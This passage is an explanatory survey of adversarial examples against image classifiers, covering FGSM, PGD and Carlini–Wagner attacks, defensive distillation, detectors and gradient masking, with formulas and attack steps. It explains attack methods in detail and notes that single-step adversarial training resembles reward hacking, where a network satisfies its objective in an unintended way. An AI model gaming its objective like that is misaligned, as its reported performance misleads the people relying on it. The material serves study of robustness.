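# Whether neural networks can be made robust to adversarial examples, and why no general defence had emerged by the late 2010s

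## What adversarial examples are and what a defence must do

An adversarial example is an input to a machine learning model that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that the model gives a wrong output. In the standard case, a neural network labels a photograph correctly, an attacker changes the brightness of the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the network then gives the photograph an absurd label. Computer security researchers call this kind of attack evasion. The subject took its present form in 2013, and researchers published many defences over the next six years. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that other researchers had quickly found fault with most of them. Researchers disagree about why, and have blamed careless testing, too little training on worst cases, the lack of proofs, the geometry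 of high-dimensional spaces, the patterns that networks learn, and the choice of problem. To weigh these explanations, we need some idea of what an attack computes and what a defence would have to rule out.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers and returns a label. In MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, each picture is a 28-by-28 grid of pixels, so the list has 784 numbers, each between 0 and 1. A neural network multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. It repeats this over several layers until it has one score for each class, then returns the class with the highest score as the label.

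The weights come from training. A loss function, L(θ, x, y), measures how badly a network with weights θ does on an image x whose correct label is y. It is near zero when the network gives y a probability close to 1, and it grows as that probability falls. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps against this gradient.

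An attacker can use backpropagation, the same procedure that computes gradients for training, to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input while keeping the weights fixed. This gradient has one entry per pixel and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Moving the image far enough in that direction will usually change the label the network assigns. Ordinary training does little to prevent this, because it makes the loss small at the training images but does not limit how steeply the loss rises near them.

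### Budgets, norms and threat models

Researchers fix a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make, and they measure the change with a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. The two norms can rank two changes in opposite orders. Shifting all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 and an ℓ2 norm of 2.8, while turning a single black pixel white gives 1 on both.

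Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, gives a practical reason for the budget. Scoring a network on an altered image requires the correct label for that image, and paying people to label every attack image is slow and expensive. If the change is small enough, the original label still applies. On this view, the budget should be as large as possible without changing the correct label, even if people can see the change. The choice of norm therefore matters. Leaving out the 1s, many of which look like 7s, Goodfellow found a 4 and a 9 in MNIST only 2.83 apart in ℓ2. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel has an ℓ2 length of 4.8, yet a 4 with this noise added is still a 4. An ℓ2 budget large enough to allow the noise would also let an attacker turn a 4 into a real 9. In ℓ∞, the closest pair with different labels was 0.76 apart, well above 0.3.

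A budget is one part of a threat model, the statement of what the attacker knows, may change and wants to achieve. Carlini and colleagues point out that without a threat model, no experiment could contradict a claim of robustness. An untargeted attacker succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attacker needs a particular one. For example, an intruder trying to get past a face recognition system has to be mistaken for somebody with access to the building. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the network, including its weights. A black-box attacker only sees the network's outputs or works on a substitute network, though papers use "black-box" for quite different degrees of access.

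Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the worst change within the budget. It can never exceed clean accuracy, because making no change is also within the budget. For most networks of useful size, nobody can compute the worst change exactly, so researchers run attacks and count the inputs on which every attack fails. This gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed on some of those inputs.

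### The two discoveries of 2013

People were deliberately deceiving learning systems before deep networks attracted interest. Biggio and Roli (2017) recount in *Wild Patterns* that Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and Lowd and Meek shortly afterwards, showed that a spammer could get a message past a linear filter by changing a few words. Nearly a decade later, two groups working independently and from different starting points used gradients to attack neural networks.

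Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted to understand what image networks had learned. They looked for the smallest change that would alter a network's answer, and according to Biggio and Roli they expected to see something happen to the background or to the shape of the object. For an image x with m pixels and a wrong label l, they posed this problem:

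minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here f is the classifier and r is the change. The second condition keeps every pixel value legal. Solving this exactly is hard in general, so they replaced it with a softer problem:

minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The loss in this formula is measured against the wrong label l, so minimising it pushes the network's answer towards l, while c sets how heavily large changes are penalised. They solved the problem with box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from successive gradients. The box constraint kept the pixels within their allowed range. They searched over c for a solution that the network labelled l. This procedure is exact for a convex loss, but a neural network's loss is not convex, so the distances they found are upper bounds on the true minimum.

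They tried the method on small MNIST classifiers, AlexNet and QuocNet. AlexNet is a deep network for ImageNet, the standard set of large photographs in a thousand classes. QuocNet has about a billion parameters and had learned from some ten million unlabelled YouTube images. For every network and every image they tried, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original. On AlexNet the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. In the randomly chosen examples they print, AlexNet labels every altered picture an ostrich.

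In the MNIST results, distortion is the root-mean-square change per pixel. The last column gives the average minimum distortion that reduced a model's accuracy on its training images to zero.

| MNIST model tested by Szegedy and colleagues | Error on unaltered test images | Average minimum distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, weak penalty on large weights | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear classifier, stronger penalty | 9.4% | 0.10 |
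| Linear classifier, extreme penalty | 20% | 0.14 |
| Network with two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Network with two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder with 400 units and a linear classifier on top | 1.9% | 0.086 |

The model that required the largest change to fool also misclassified a fifth of the ordinary test digits, and the attack still succeeded on every image.

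Random noise reduces accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. When Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, roughly sixteen times the size of the adversarial changes, a person could barely read the digits, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. A network can therefore do well on noisy images and still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, and testing it with more noise will not reveal that vulnerability.

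They also found that an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. To test whether this depended on shared training data, they split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained two networks of different shapes on the first half and one on the second. At minimum distortion, the altered digits caused errors of 5.1% to 8.2% on networks trained on the other half, against 2.2% to 2.6% for Gaussian noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, the errors across the halves rose to between 22% and 50%, while noise of that size still caused less than 3%. Between the two networks that shared a training set, the enlarged changes transferred almost perfectly, at 96% and 98%. The paper's abstract makes transfer sound stronger than the minimum-distortion results do, and the effect clearly grows with the size of the changes. Later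 work on photographs gave stronger evidence. Goodfellow reproduces a 2016 result by Liu and colleagues, who made images that fooled four ImageNet networks at once and then tested them on a fifth. The fifth network classified at most 6% of them correctly, though these changes were larger, about 17 brightness steps per pixel. Transfer makes black-box attacks practical, since an attacker can train a substitute network and attack that.

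The other group came from computer security. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, describe work they first published in 2013, a few months before the paper by Szegedy's group. Goodfellow, who worked on the latter, treats the two as concurrent and has an email about it from 2012. Biggio and Corona's group studied classifiers that sorted PDF files into malicious and legitimate. Each classifier computes a score g(x), positive for malicious files, and the attacker wants the lowest possible score while keeping the file within a distance d_max of the original. The group's algorithm repeatedly takes a step down the gradient of g, moving the point back to the edge of the permitted region whenever it falls outside.

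Removing content from a PDF tends to corrupt it, so Biggio and colleagues allowed the attacker only to add keywords. Five to ten additions were enough to get malicious files past a linear classifier almost every time. An attacker who did not know the classifier, and trained a surrogate on just 100 files, did only slightly worse. Biggio and Roli describe this as the first demonstration of transfer. Neural networks at first looked much more robust because their score was nearly flat over large regions, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack stalled. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the file towards known legitimate ones, the attack resumed and the networks' apparent advantage shrank. Researchers later gave the name gradient masking to this condition, in which the gradients no longer guide an attack but the adversarial examples still exist.

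Szegedy's group looked for the smallest change that would succeed, while Biggio's group fixed the size of the change and measured how much damage it could do. Biggio and Roli consider the latter a better test of security, since a real attacker has no reason to stop at the first change that barely works. Robust accuracy follows Biggio's approach.

### Two standard attacks

L-BFGS was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs a single gradient:

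x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry of the gradient, so every pixel moves by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss. This single step uses the whole ℓ∞ budget.

A classifier with three inputs is enough to follow the arithmetic. Let its weights be (2, −1, 1) and its bias −0.5, and let it answer "class A" when the score is positive and "class B" when it is negative. For the input (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), which belongs to class A, the score is

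2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.2

and the answer is correct. The loss rises as the score falls, so its gradient points against the weights and has the signs (−, +, −). With ε = 0.1, FGSM produces the input (0.4, 0.5, 0.0), and the new score is

2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.0 − 0.5 = −0.2

The classifier now outputs B. No input changed by more than 0.1, but every change shifted the score in the same direction, for a total of 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.4. Random changes of the same size would partly cancel and, on average, leave the score unchanged. For a linear classifier like this one, FGSM shifts the score as far as the budget allows. With hundreds of pixels instead of three inputs, the total shift is far larger, and Goodfellow and colleagues took this to explain adversarial examples in general.

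FGSM is only an approximation on deep networks, but it still caused high error rates. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it raised the error rate of a maxout network, a strong design at the time, to 89.4%, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. At ε = 0.1, a similar network misclassified 87.15% of the perturbed images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes.

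One long step can overshoot when the loss surface bends. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead. In the ℓ∞ form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the attack runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
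3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Move any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value back to the limit, and keep all values legal.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the loss stops rising, then start again from other random points and keep the worst result.

Each iteration computes xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))), where Π is the projection in step 4. Biggio's earlier algorithm has the same basic structure, and Kurakin and colleagues published a version without the random start in 2016. Mądry and colleagues added evidence that the attack finds nearly the worst case. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, and the final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They acknowledged that an isolated, much worse point could still exist that following gradients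 would not reach.

### What "robust" would have to mean

For a single image x with label y, the requirement fits on one line:

f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The toy classifier meets this requirement at the input above for any ε below 0.05, because a permitted change can lower its score of 0.2 by at most 4ε. No such simple calculation works for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues state the goal for a whole population of images as making the expected value of max L(θ, x + δ, y) small, where the maximum is over all permitted changes δ. If that maximum is small enough at an image, no permitted attack succeeds there, including attacks not yet invented. Training a network directly towards this goal is called adversarial training.

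A defence must withstand every change an attacker is allowed to make to an image. Even if the attacker may only move each of the 784 pixels of a digit up or down by ε, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible results, a number with 237 digits. The defender has to rule out all of them, for every image that might arrive, because the attacker needs only one to work. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because it is a claim that no attack exists, which a list of failed attacks cannot establish. Random sampling is a poor substitute for proof. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, while an attacker using a gradient may find one directly.

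The defender also has to assume that the attacker knows the defence. Cryptographers have made this assumption, known as Kerckhoffs' principle, since the nineteenth century. It permits a secret key, or random numbers drawn afresh for each input, but rules out relying on a secret method. Goodfellow thinks the problem remained unsolved mainly because the defender has to commit to a method first, as anyone who releases a product does, and the attacker can then study the defence and design an attack for it. When the attacker has to commit first, the defender can train on the resulting images and usually wins.

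All of this applies only to changes within the stated budget and norm. Real attackers don't have to stay within those limits and can, for example, put stickers on a road sign. Carlini and colleagues concede that the norm-bounded threat model is highly limited, but they defend it as a minimum, arguing that a network that fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones.

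Before the first defences for deep networks appeared, a failed attack had already given a misleading impression of a model's robustness. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tested a nonlinear malware detector with the most aggressive evasion strategy they could think of, and it succeeded on 0.025% of the malicious files. They suggested that the detector's complicated nonlinear transformation was too hard to invert. Biggio and Roli instead attribute the result to the strategy, which suited linear classifiers and was too crude for this one. Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient attack of Biggio's group to show that nonlinear detectors of this kind could be evaded.

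## The defences of 2014 to 2017 and the attacks that broke them

### Training on single-step examples

The most direct defence is to put adversarial examples into the training set with their correct labels. Szegedy's group tried this in 2013, but L-BFGS was too slow to supply examples in bulk. FGSM was fast enough for Goodfellow and colleagues to generate new examples against the network's current weights throughout training. Their training objective gave equal weight to the loss on each ordinary image and the loss on its FGSM version.

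On MNIST, adversarial training cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9% and slightly improved accuracy on unaltered digits. When Goodfellow and colleagues instead trained two networks on digits with random noise, the networks still misclassified 86% and 90% of FGSM examples. The adversarially trained network remained badly calibrated, however, with an average confidence of 81.4% in its wrong answers.

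Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, moved the method from digits to ImageNet. They trained Inception v3, a large image network, on 50 machines, and replaced half the images in every batch with adversarial versions. In their first attempt, a network trained on FGSM examples was more accurate on attacked photographs (86% to 89%) than on ordinary ones (76.6%). FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, and the network had learned to infer the label from the perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. They avoided it with a variant of FGSM that doesn't use the correct label and instead takes one step towards the class the network rates least likely.

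With that variant, the trained network kept 73.9% accuracy under the one-step attack at a budget of 16 brightness steps out of 255, while an ordinary network kept 29.5%. Training this way lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one percentage point. But when Kurakin and colleagues repeated the same step many times in small increments, the trained network's accuracy fell to 29.1% at a budget of 2 and to 1.5% at a budget of 16. The ordinary network scored 23.3% and 0.7%, so the training gave almost no protection against this attack. They also tried training on the iterated examples, which took a lot of computation and brought no benefit.

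They were still optimistic about defending against black-box attacks. Of the one-step examples that fooled the network they came from, 47% to 59% also fooled another network, compared with only 9% to 15% for the iterated least-likely-class attack. An attacker without access to the weights therefore seemed to have no good option, because the trained network resisted the one-step examples and the iterated examples that could defeat it rarely transferred.

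### Gradient masking

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found that the same trained network's resistance to one-step attacks was misleading. They tested it on adversarial examples made on other networks and with a new attack that uses half the budget on a random step, then computes a single gradient. The table gives error rates on ImageNet at a budget of about 16 brightness steps.

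| Attack on Inception v3 | Ordinary training | Single-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step along the network's own gradient | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step computed on a different network, Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

A perturbation computed from another network's weights does more damage to the trained network than one computed from its own. This is the reverse of what happens with an ordinary network, and it should not happen if the trained network is really robust. In the last two rows, replacing the first of two gradient steps with a random one made the attack stronger, so near the original image the trained network's gradient was a worse guide than a random direction.

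Tramèr and colleagues explain this by looking at what the training objective rewards. Instead of the worst loss within the budget, single-step training makes L(θ, x′, y) small, where x′ is whatever image the one-step attack produces. There are two ways to do that:

- make the loss low everywhere within the budget, so that no adversarial example exists, or
- bend the loss surface close to each training image, so that the one-step attack moves to a harmless place while L(θ, x′, y) stays far below the true maximum.

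The second is possible because the weights being trained also determine the gradient that the attack follows. Suppose an attacker may change one pixel by up to 0.1, and lowering it by 0.1 would fool the network. If a small ripple in the loss makes it slope upwards at the pixel's original value, FGSM raises the pixel by 0.1 and the label stays correct, even though lowering the pixel would still fool the network. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a learning system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

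Their measurements fit this account. The one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterated attack could find on the ordinary network, but only 7% on the trained network. The trained network's gradients pointed the wrong way rather than vanishing, since their average length was 0.17, against 0.10 for the ordinary network. The training had weakened the attack itself rather than teaching the network to withstand it, because one-step examples made on the trained network were also less effective against networks with no defence. They caused 31.1% error on Inception v4, while those made on the ordinary Inception v3 caused 39.2%.

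Tramèr and colleagues identified this as gradient masking, a term they credit to a 2016 paper by Papernot and others. Biggio's group had encountered a milder form in 2013. The new finding was that training could produce masking that nobody had designed in.

The claim about black-box attacks was therefore too strong, although the trained network did better than an ordinary one against adversarial examples transferred from other networks. Tramèr and colleagues tried to increase this advantage by adding perturbations computed on other, fixed networks to the training data. Training cannot weaken these perturbations, because they do not depend on the weights of the network being trained. On Inception ResNet v2, a related network, this "ensemble" training reduced the highest error under a range of transferred attacks from 34.5% to 27.0%, with an error of 20.2% on unperturbed images. It brought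 no improvement against white-box attacks that used the random step or several steps.

A version of this network came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition between attacks and defences. The winner of the final round used a different denoising method and averaged 95.3% accuracy over all submitted attacks, but its worst-case accuracy was 11.8%. The highest worst-case accuracy was 53.6%, from an entry that randomly perturbed each image before passing it to Tramèr's network.

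Adding the random step during training did not make one-step training robust to multi-step attacks either. An MNIST network trained this way scored over 90% against the attack it had trained on and 18.0% against PGD with 20 steps. One-step training remained attractive because it took little compute. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) proposed three extra penalty terms to reduce masking, and claimed that they made networks robust to multi-step attacks. Mądry's group had meanwhile trained on PGD examples, which took more compute.

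### Defensive distillation

A year before the ImageNet experiment, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a defence that required no adversarial examples. They reported that it cut an attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5% on one of their networks. The method became popular. Its failure is the clearest example of gradient masking from this period because we can follow it with simple arithmetic.

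The final layer of a classifier turns its scores, called logits and written z, into probabilities. It does this with the softmax function, here with an extra number T, the temperature:

softmax(z, T)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

An ordinary network uses T = 1. Raising T pulls the probabilities closer together. With two classes and logits of 5 and 0, the first class has a probability of 99.3% at T = 1 but only 51.2% at T = 100.

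Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had introduced distillation as a way of compressing a large network into a small one. Papernot's version keeps both networks the same size:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, in the usual way but with a high temperature, for example T = 100.
2. Run the teacher on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities. These are "soft labels". A 7 might get an 80% probability of being a 7 and 20% of being a 1.
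3. Train a second network on the soft labels, again at T = 100.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and put the second network into use.

Soft labels were meant to discourage the second network from fitting its training data too closely, and so remove the blind spots where adversarial examples were thought to lie. The fourth step turned out to be the important one. During training the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network has to learn logits about 100 times larger than usual to produce confident answers. When the temperature returns to 1, the division stops but the large logits remain. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that on MNIST the absolute values of the ten logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

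If two classes have logits of 10 and −100, the gap between them is 110. At T = 100 the gap shrinks to 1.1, and the softmax gives the classes probabilities of 75% and 25%, so the network is not very confident. At T = 1 the second class gets a probability of about e⁻¹¹⁰, or 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸. With the standard loss, the gradient with respect to each logit is also this size. The smallest positive number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the gradient as zero. Backpropagation multiplies that zero through every earlier layer, so the attacker gets a gradient of zero for every pixel. FGSM takes the sign of zero and leaves the image unchanged, while L-BFGS stops at its first step.

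Papernot and colleagues reported in their abstract that distillation reduced the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰, and offered this as the explanation for the defence's success. But adversarial examples can lie as close as before even when the gradients at T = 1 are small. The temperature does not affect which logit is largest, so it does not change the label the finished network assigns to any image.

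An attacker can therefore easily repair the attack by dividing the logits by T again before computing gradients. Carlini and Wagner made this change and two other small ones to the attack that Papernot's group had used, which changes a few pixels at a time by large amounts. On distilled MNIST networks, the modified attack produced a chosen wrong label for 96.4% of images by changing an average of 4.7% of the pixels. On an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time. The comparison is slightly unfair to distillation, since Carlini and Wagner had tuned the attack against it, but there is little sign that distillation added any security.

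Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that defensive distillation also stopped FGSM. Carlini and Wagner found that dividing the logits by T did not make FGSM work again, and said they could not explain why. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) records that Papernot and colleagues later revised the method to deal with its numerical instability.

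### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Repairing one old attack showed that distillation was weak, but it was still possible that other defences would stop that attack for better reasons. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner set out to build an attack strong enough to serve as a general test. It starts from nearly the same problem that Szegedy's group had posed. For an image x and a target label t, it looks for a change δ that solves

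minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The first term keeps the change small. The second, f, must be zero or negative exactly when the network outputs t. Carlini and Wagner tested, on 1,000 cases, every combination of seven versions of f and three ways of keeping pixel values legal.

**The loss.** The version they chose works on the logits Z and never touches the softmax:

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

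If the target's logit is 2 and the highest of the others is 9, f equals 7. It falls steadily as the gap narrows and reaches zero when the two logits are equal. With κ = 0, f falls no further, while a larger κ makes the attack continue until the target leads by κ. Because f does not use the softmax, distillation cannot reduce its gradient to zero. On undefended MNIST networks with random targets, the same formula succeeded 44% of the time when applied to probabilities and every time when applied to logits.

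**The change of variables.** An optimiser will happily propose a pixel with brightness 1.3. Clipping such values back to 1 after every step confuses optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Clipping inside the loss creates flat spots, because once a pixel is past the limit, moving it slightly has no effect. Carlini and Wagner instead wrote each pixel as

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

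and optimised over w. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every value of w gives a legal pixel and the constraint disappears.

If the constant c is too small, the attack leaves the image almost unchanged. If it is too large, the attack changes the label with little regard to the size of the change to the image. The best c was usually the smallest one for which the attack still succeeded. A binary search finds it by trying 20 values, with up to 10,000 optimisation steps for each. The difficulty of choosing c also explains why losses on probabilities work badly. For one of the rejected losses, the gradient was around 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, so a c large enough to start changing the image is hundreds of thousands of times too large by the end.

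Carlini and Wagner built versions of the attack for the ℓ2 norm, the ℓ∞ norm and the number of pixels changed. All three found an adversarial example with the chosen target for every image tested on distilled networks, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Distillation had been claimed to reduce the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

That figure should be read with care, because Papernot's attack stopped after changing 112 pixels, whereas Carlini and Wagner counted a success however large the change. The distances are more informative. On distilled MNIST networks, their attack needed to change 19 pixels on average, well under the 112-pixel limit, compared with 16 on ordinary networks. The average ℓ2 length of the change rose from 1.76 to 2.2. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.33 to 0.60, a larger relative gain than their phrase "almost no value" suggests, though changes of that size are still very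 hard to see.

Their experiment with temperature is more damaging to the defence. In the original work, the attack's success on MNIST fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100, so raising the temperature seemed to make the network more secure. With the new ℓ2 attack, the distance to the nearest adversarial example had no relation to temperature (a correlation of −0.05), which showed that a higher temperature had only made one particular attack fail more often.

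Carlini and Wagner also broke distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary network, with κ set high so that the network was very confident in the wrong label, and tested them on the distilled network. Nearly all such examples transferred between two ordinary networks once κ reached about 20, but κ had to reach 40 for all of them to transfer to a distilled network. They recommended this transfer test as a standard check because it works even when a defence blocks gradients completely.

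### Ten detectors

By 2017 several groups had given up on classifying adversarial examples correctly and were trying to detect and reject them instead. This seemed easier, because a detector has to determine only whether an image has been tampered with, not what it shows. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten such proposals from seven papers.

They tested the detectors against three kinds of attacker. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists and attacks only the classifier. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and all its parameters. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's type and training method, but has to build a substitute from separate data and rely on attacks on the substitute transferring to the original.

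The detectors fall into four families. Three detectors add a neural network, or an extra output class, trained to recognise adversarial examples. Three use principal component analysis, which expresses data as a sum of patterns ordered by how much variation each accounts for. Two test statistically whether images, or the network's internal responses to them, come from the same distribution as natural ones. The last two alter the computation and observe the effect, one by blurring the image and the other by dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. The table gives the average ℓ2 distance to the adversarial examples found; without a detector, the figure on MNIST was 2.05.

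| Detector | Against an attacker unaware of it | Against an attacker who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | Catches 98.5% on MNIST | Attack always succeeds; distance 2.26 |
| Second network that examines the image | Catches 98% on MNIST | Attack always succeeds; distance 2.31 |
| Second network that examines inner layers | Catches 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | Distance rises from 0.169 to 0.227 |
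| Weight on the last principal components | Works on MNIST; no signal on CIFAR-10 | Attack leaves those components unchanged |
| Classifier limited to the first principal components | Not tested separately | Less robust on MNIST than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of inner layers | First stage catches 62% on MNIST, with 37% false alarms | No special attack needed |
| Statistical test on a whole set of images | Fails with 100 MNIST images and with 10,000 from CIFAR-10 | No special attack needed |
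| Density of responses in the last hidden layer | Works on MNIST; fails on CIFAR-10 | Distance 3.81 on MNIST |
| Disagreement between runs with dropout | Catches 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% success; distance 3.68 on MNIST, 1.1 on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring the image | Neutralises 80% of low-confidence examples | Distance does not increase |

Some of these defences failed even against attacks that were not tailored to them. The network that examined inner layers had caught 99% of examples from FGSM and other simple attacks. It caught 81% of examples from the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack, and only by also rejecting more than a quarter of natural images.

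For the others, Carlini and Wagner included the detector in the attack. Where a second network D gives a positive score to suspicious images, they combined it with the classifier's logits Z into a single classifier with one extra class:

G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ for the N real classes

G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ

When the top logit is positive, the extra class scores highest only if D is above zero. Any image that G assigns to the target class has therefore fooled both the classifier and the detector, so the attacker can run the usual attack on G as if it were an ordinary network. The attacker did not need full knowledge. When Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker half the MNIST training data and the defender the other half, examples made on the attacker's copy got past the extra-class detector 98% of the time.

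The dropout detector was harder to defeat. It runs the network about 30 times with different parts switched off and rejects the image if the answers vary too much. When Carlini and Wagner again combined the detector and classifier, the detector still caught 60% of the examples, and it would have seemed fairly effective had they stopped there. They traced this result to the detector's use of probabilities instead of logits, which left the search without a good value of c. They then used a different loss to find images that many randomly thinned copies of the network all classify as the target label. Because the copies agree on these images, the detector accepts them. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

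Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten defences that they had not completely broken. On CIFAR-10 it increased the distance an attack had to move an image about fivefold, though people still could not see the changes. On MNIST the result is less certain than the attack's success rates suggest. An ℓ2 distance of 3.68 or 3.81 is larger than the 2.83 that Goodfellow found between a real 4 and a real 9, and they acknowledge that a person begins to notice changes of this size.

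MNIST also misled researchers in the other direction, by making some detectors look more effective than they were. The detector based on the last principal components worked on MNIST because pixels at the border of its images are nearly always exactly zero, while an ordinary attack leaves them slightly above zero. This was a peculiarity of the dataset, and on CIFAR-10 there was no such difference to detect. The density test was among the best on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it rated 80% of adversarial examples as more natural than the images they came from. Carlini and Wagner concluded that results on MNIST alone were not enough to support a defence.

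Tramèr and colleagues found another reason to doubt MNIST as a test of defences. More than 80% of its pixels are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8, so a change of up to 0.3 per pixel can push very few of them across the midpoint. Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 before giving the image to an ordinary network kept the error under an iterated white-box attack to 11.4%, about as good as the network Mądry's group had trained on PGD examples. Tramèr and colleagues knew of no equally simple defence for photographs.

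### What the failures had in common

The headline figures for these defences came from attacks that their designers had not adapted to them, and the attacks that broke them were mostly modest revisions of existing ones. Adding a random first step broke one-step adversarial training, and dividing by a constant broke distillation. Most of the detectors failed against an attack with an extra term in the loss or a stronger standard attack. Adversarial examples made on a substitute network also worked against one-step training, distillation and several of the detectors, so these defences had not removed the adversarial examples, and anyone with a substitute network could find them. Ensemble training did make transferred attacks less effective, and dropout forced the attacker to make larger changes, but neither stopped a white-box attacker who knew about the defence.

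## The view that defences failed because they were badly tested

Between 2016 and 2020, Nicholas Carlini, David Wagner, Anish Athalye and Florian Tramèr, in various combinations and with other colleagues, broke about thirty published defences and detectors. They concluded that the designers had tested their defences with weak attacks of their own and reported the failure of those attacks as evidence that the defences were strong.

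A defence could look robust in tests because attacks can miss adversarial examples, and so give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. PGD rarely misses them on an ordinary network, where the gradients are useful for finding them. But a defence alters the network and may spoil the gradients. Even an honest researcher who tries twenty ideas and publishes whichever scores best under a standard attack will tend to publish one that spoils gradients, because there are many ways to make an attack fail and few known ways to remove adversarial examples.

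### Nine defences from one conference

To find out how common the problem was, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined the papers accepted that year by the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's main venues. They kept those that claimed robustness against a white-box attacker without offering a proof. This excluded two certified defences and ensemble training, which claimed only black-box security. Nine papers remained, one of which proposed a way to detect adversarial examples without calling it a defence. Because they selected the papers by this rule, the result is hard to dismiss as cherry-picking.

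Athalye and colleagues attacked each defence under the threat model its designers had chosen. Only four of the nine came with complete source code. Carlini and colleagues later recalled that re-implementing the defences took five times as long as attacking them.

Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients, Athalye and colleagues' term for gradient masking that results from how a defence is built. The researchers identified three kinds and found a way to overcome each. In single-step adversarial training, by contrast, the network had learned to mask its gradients.

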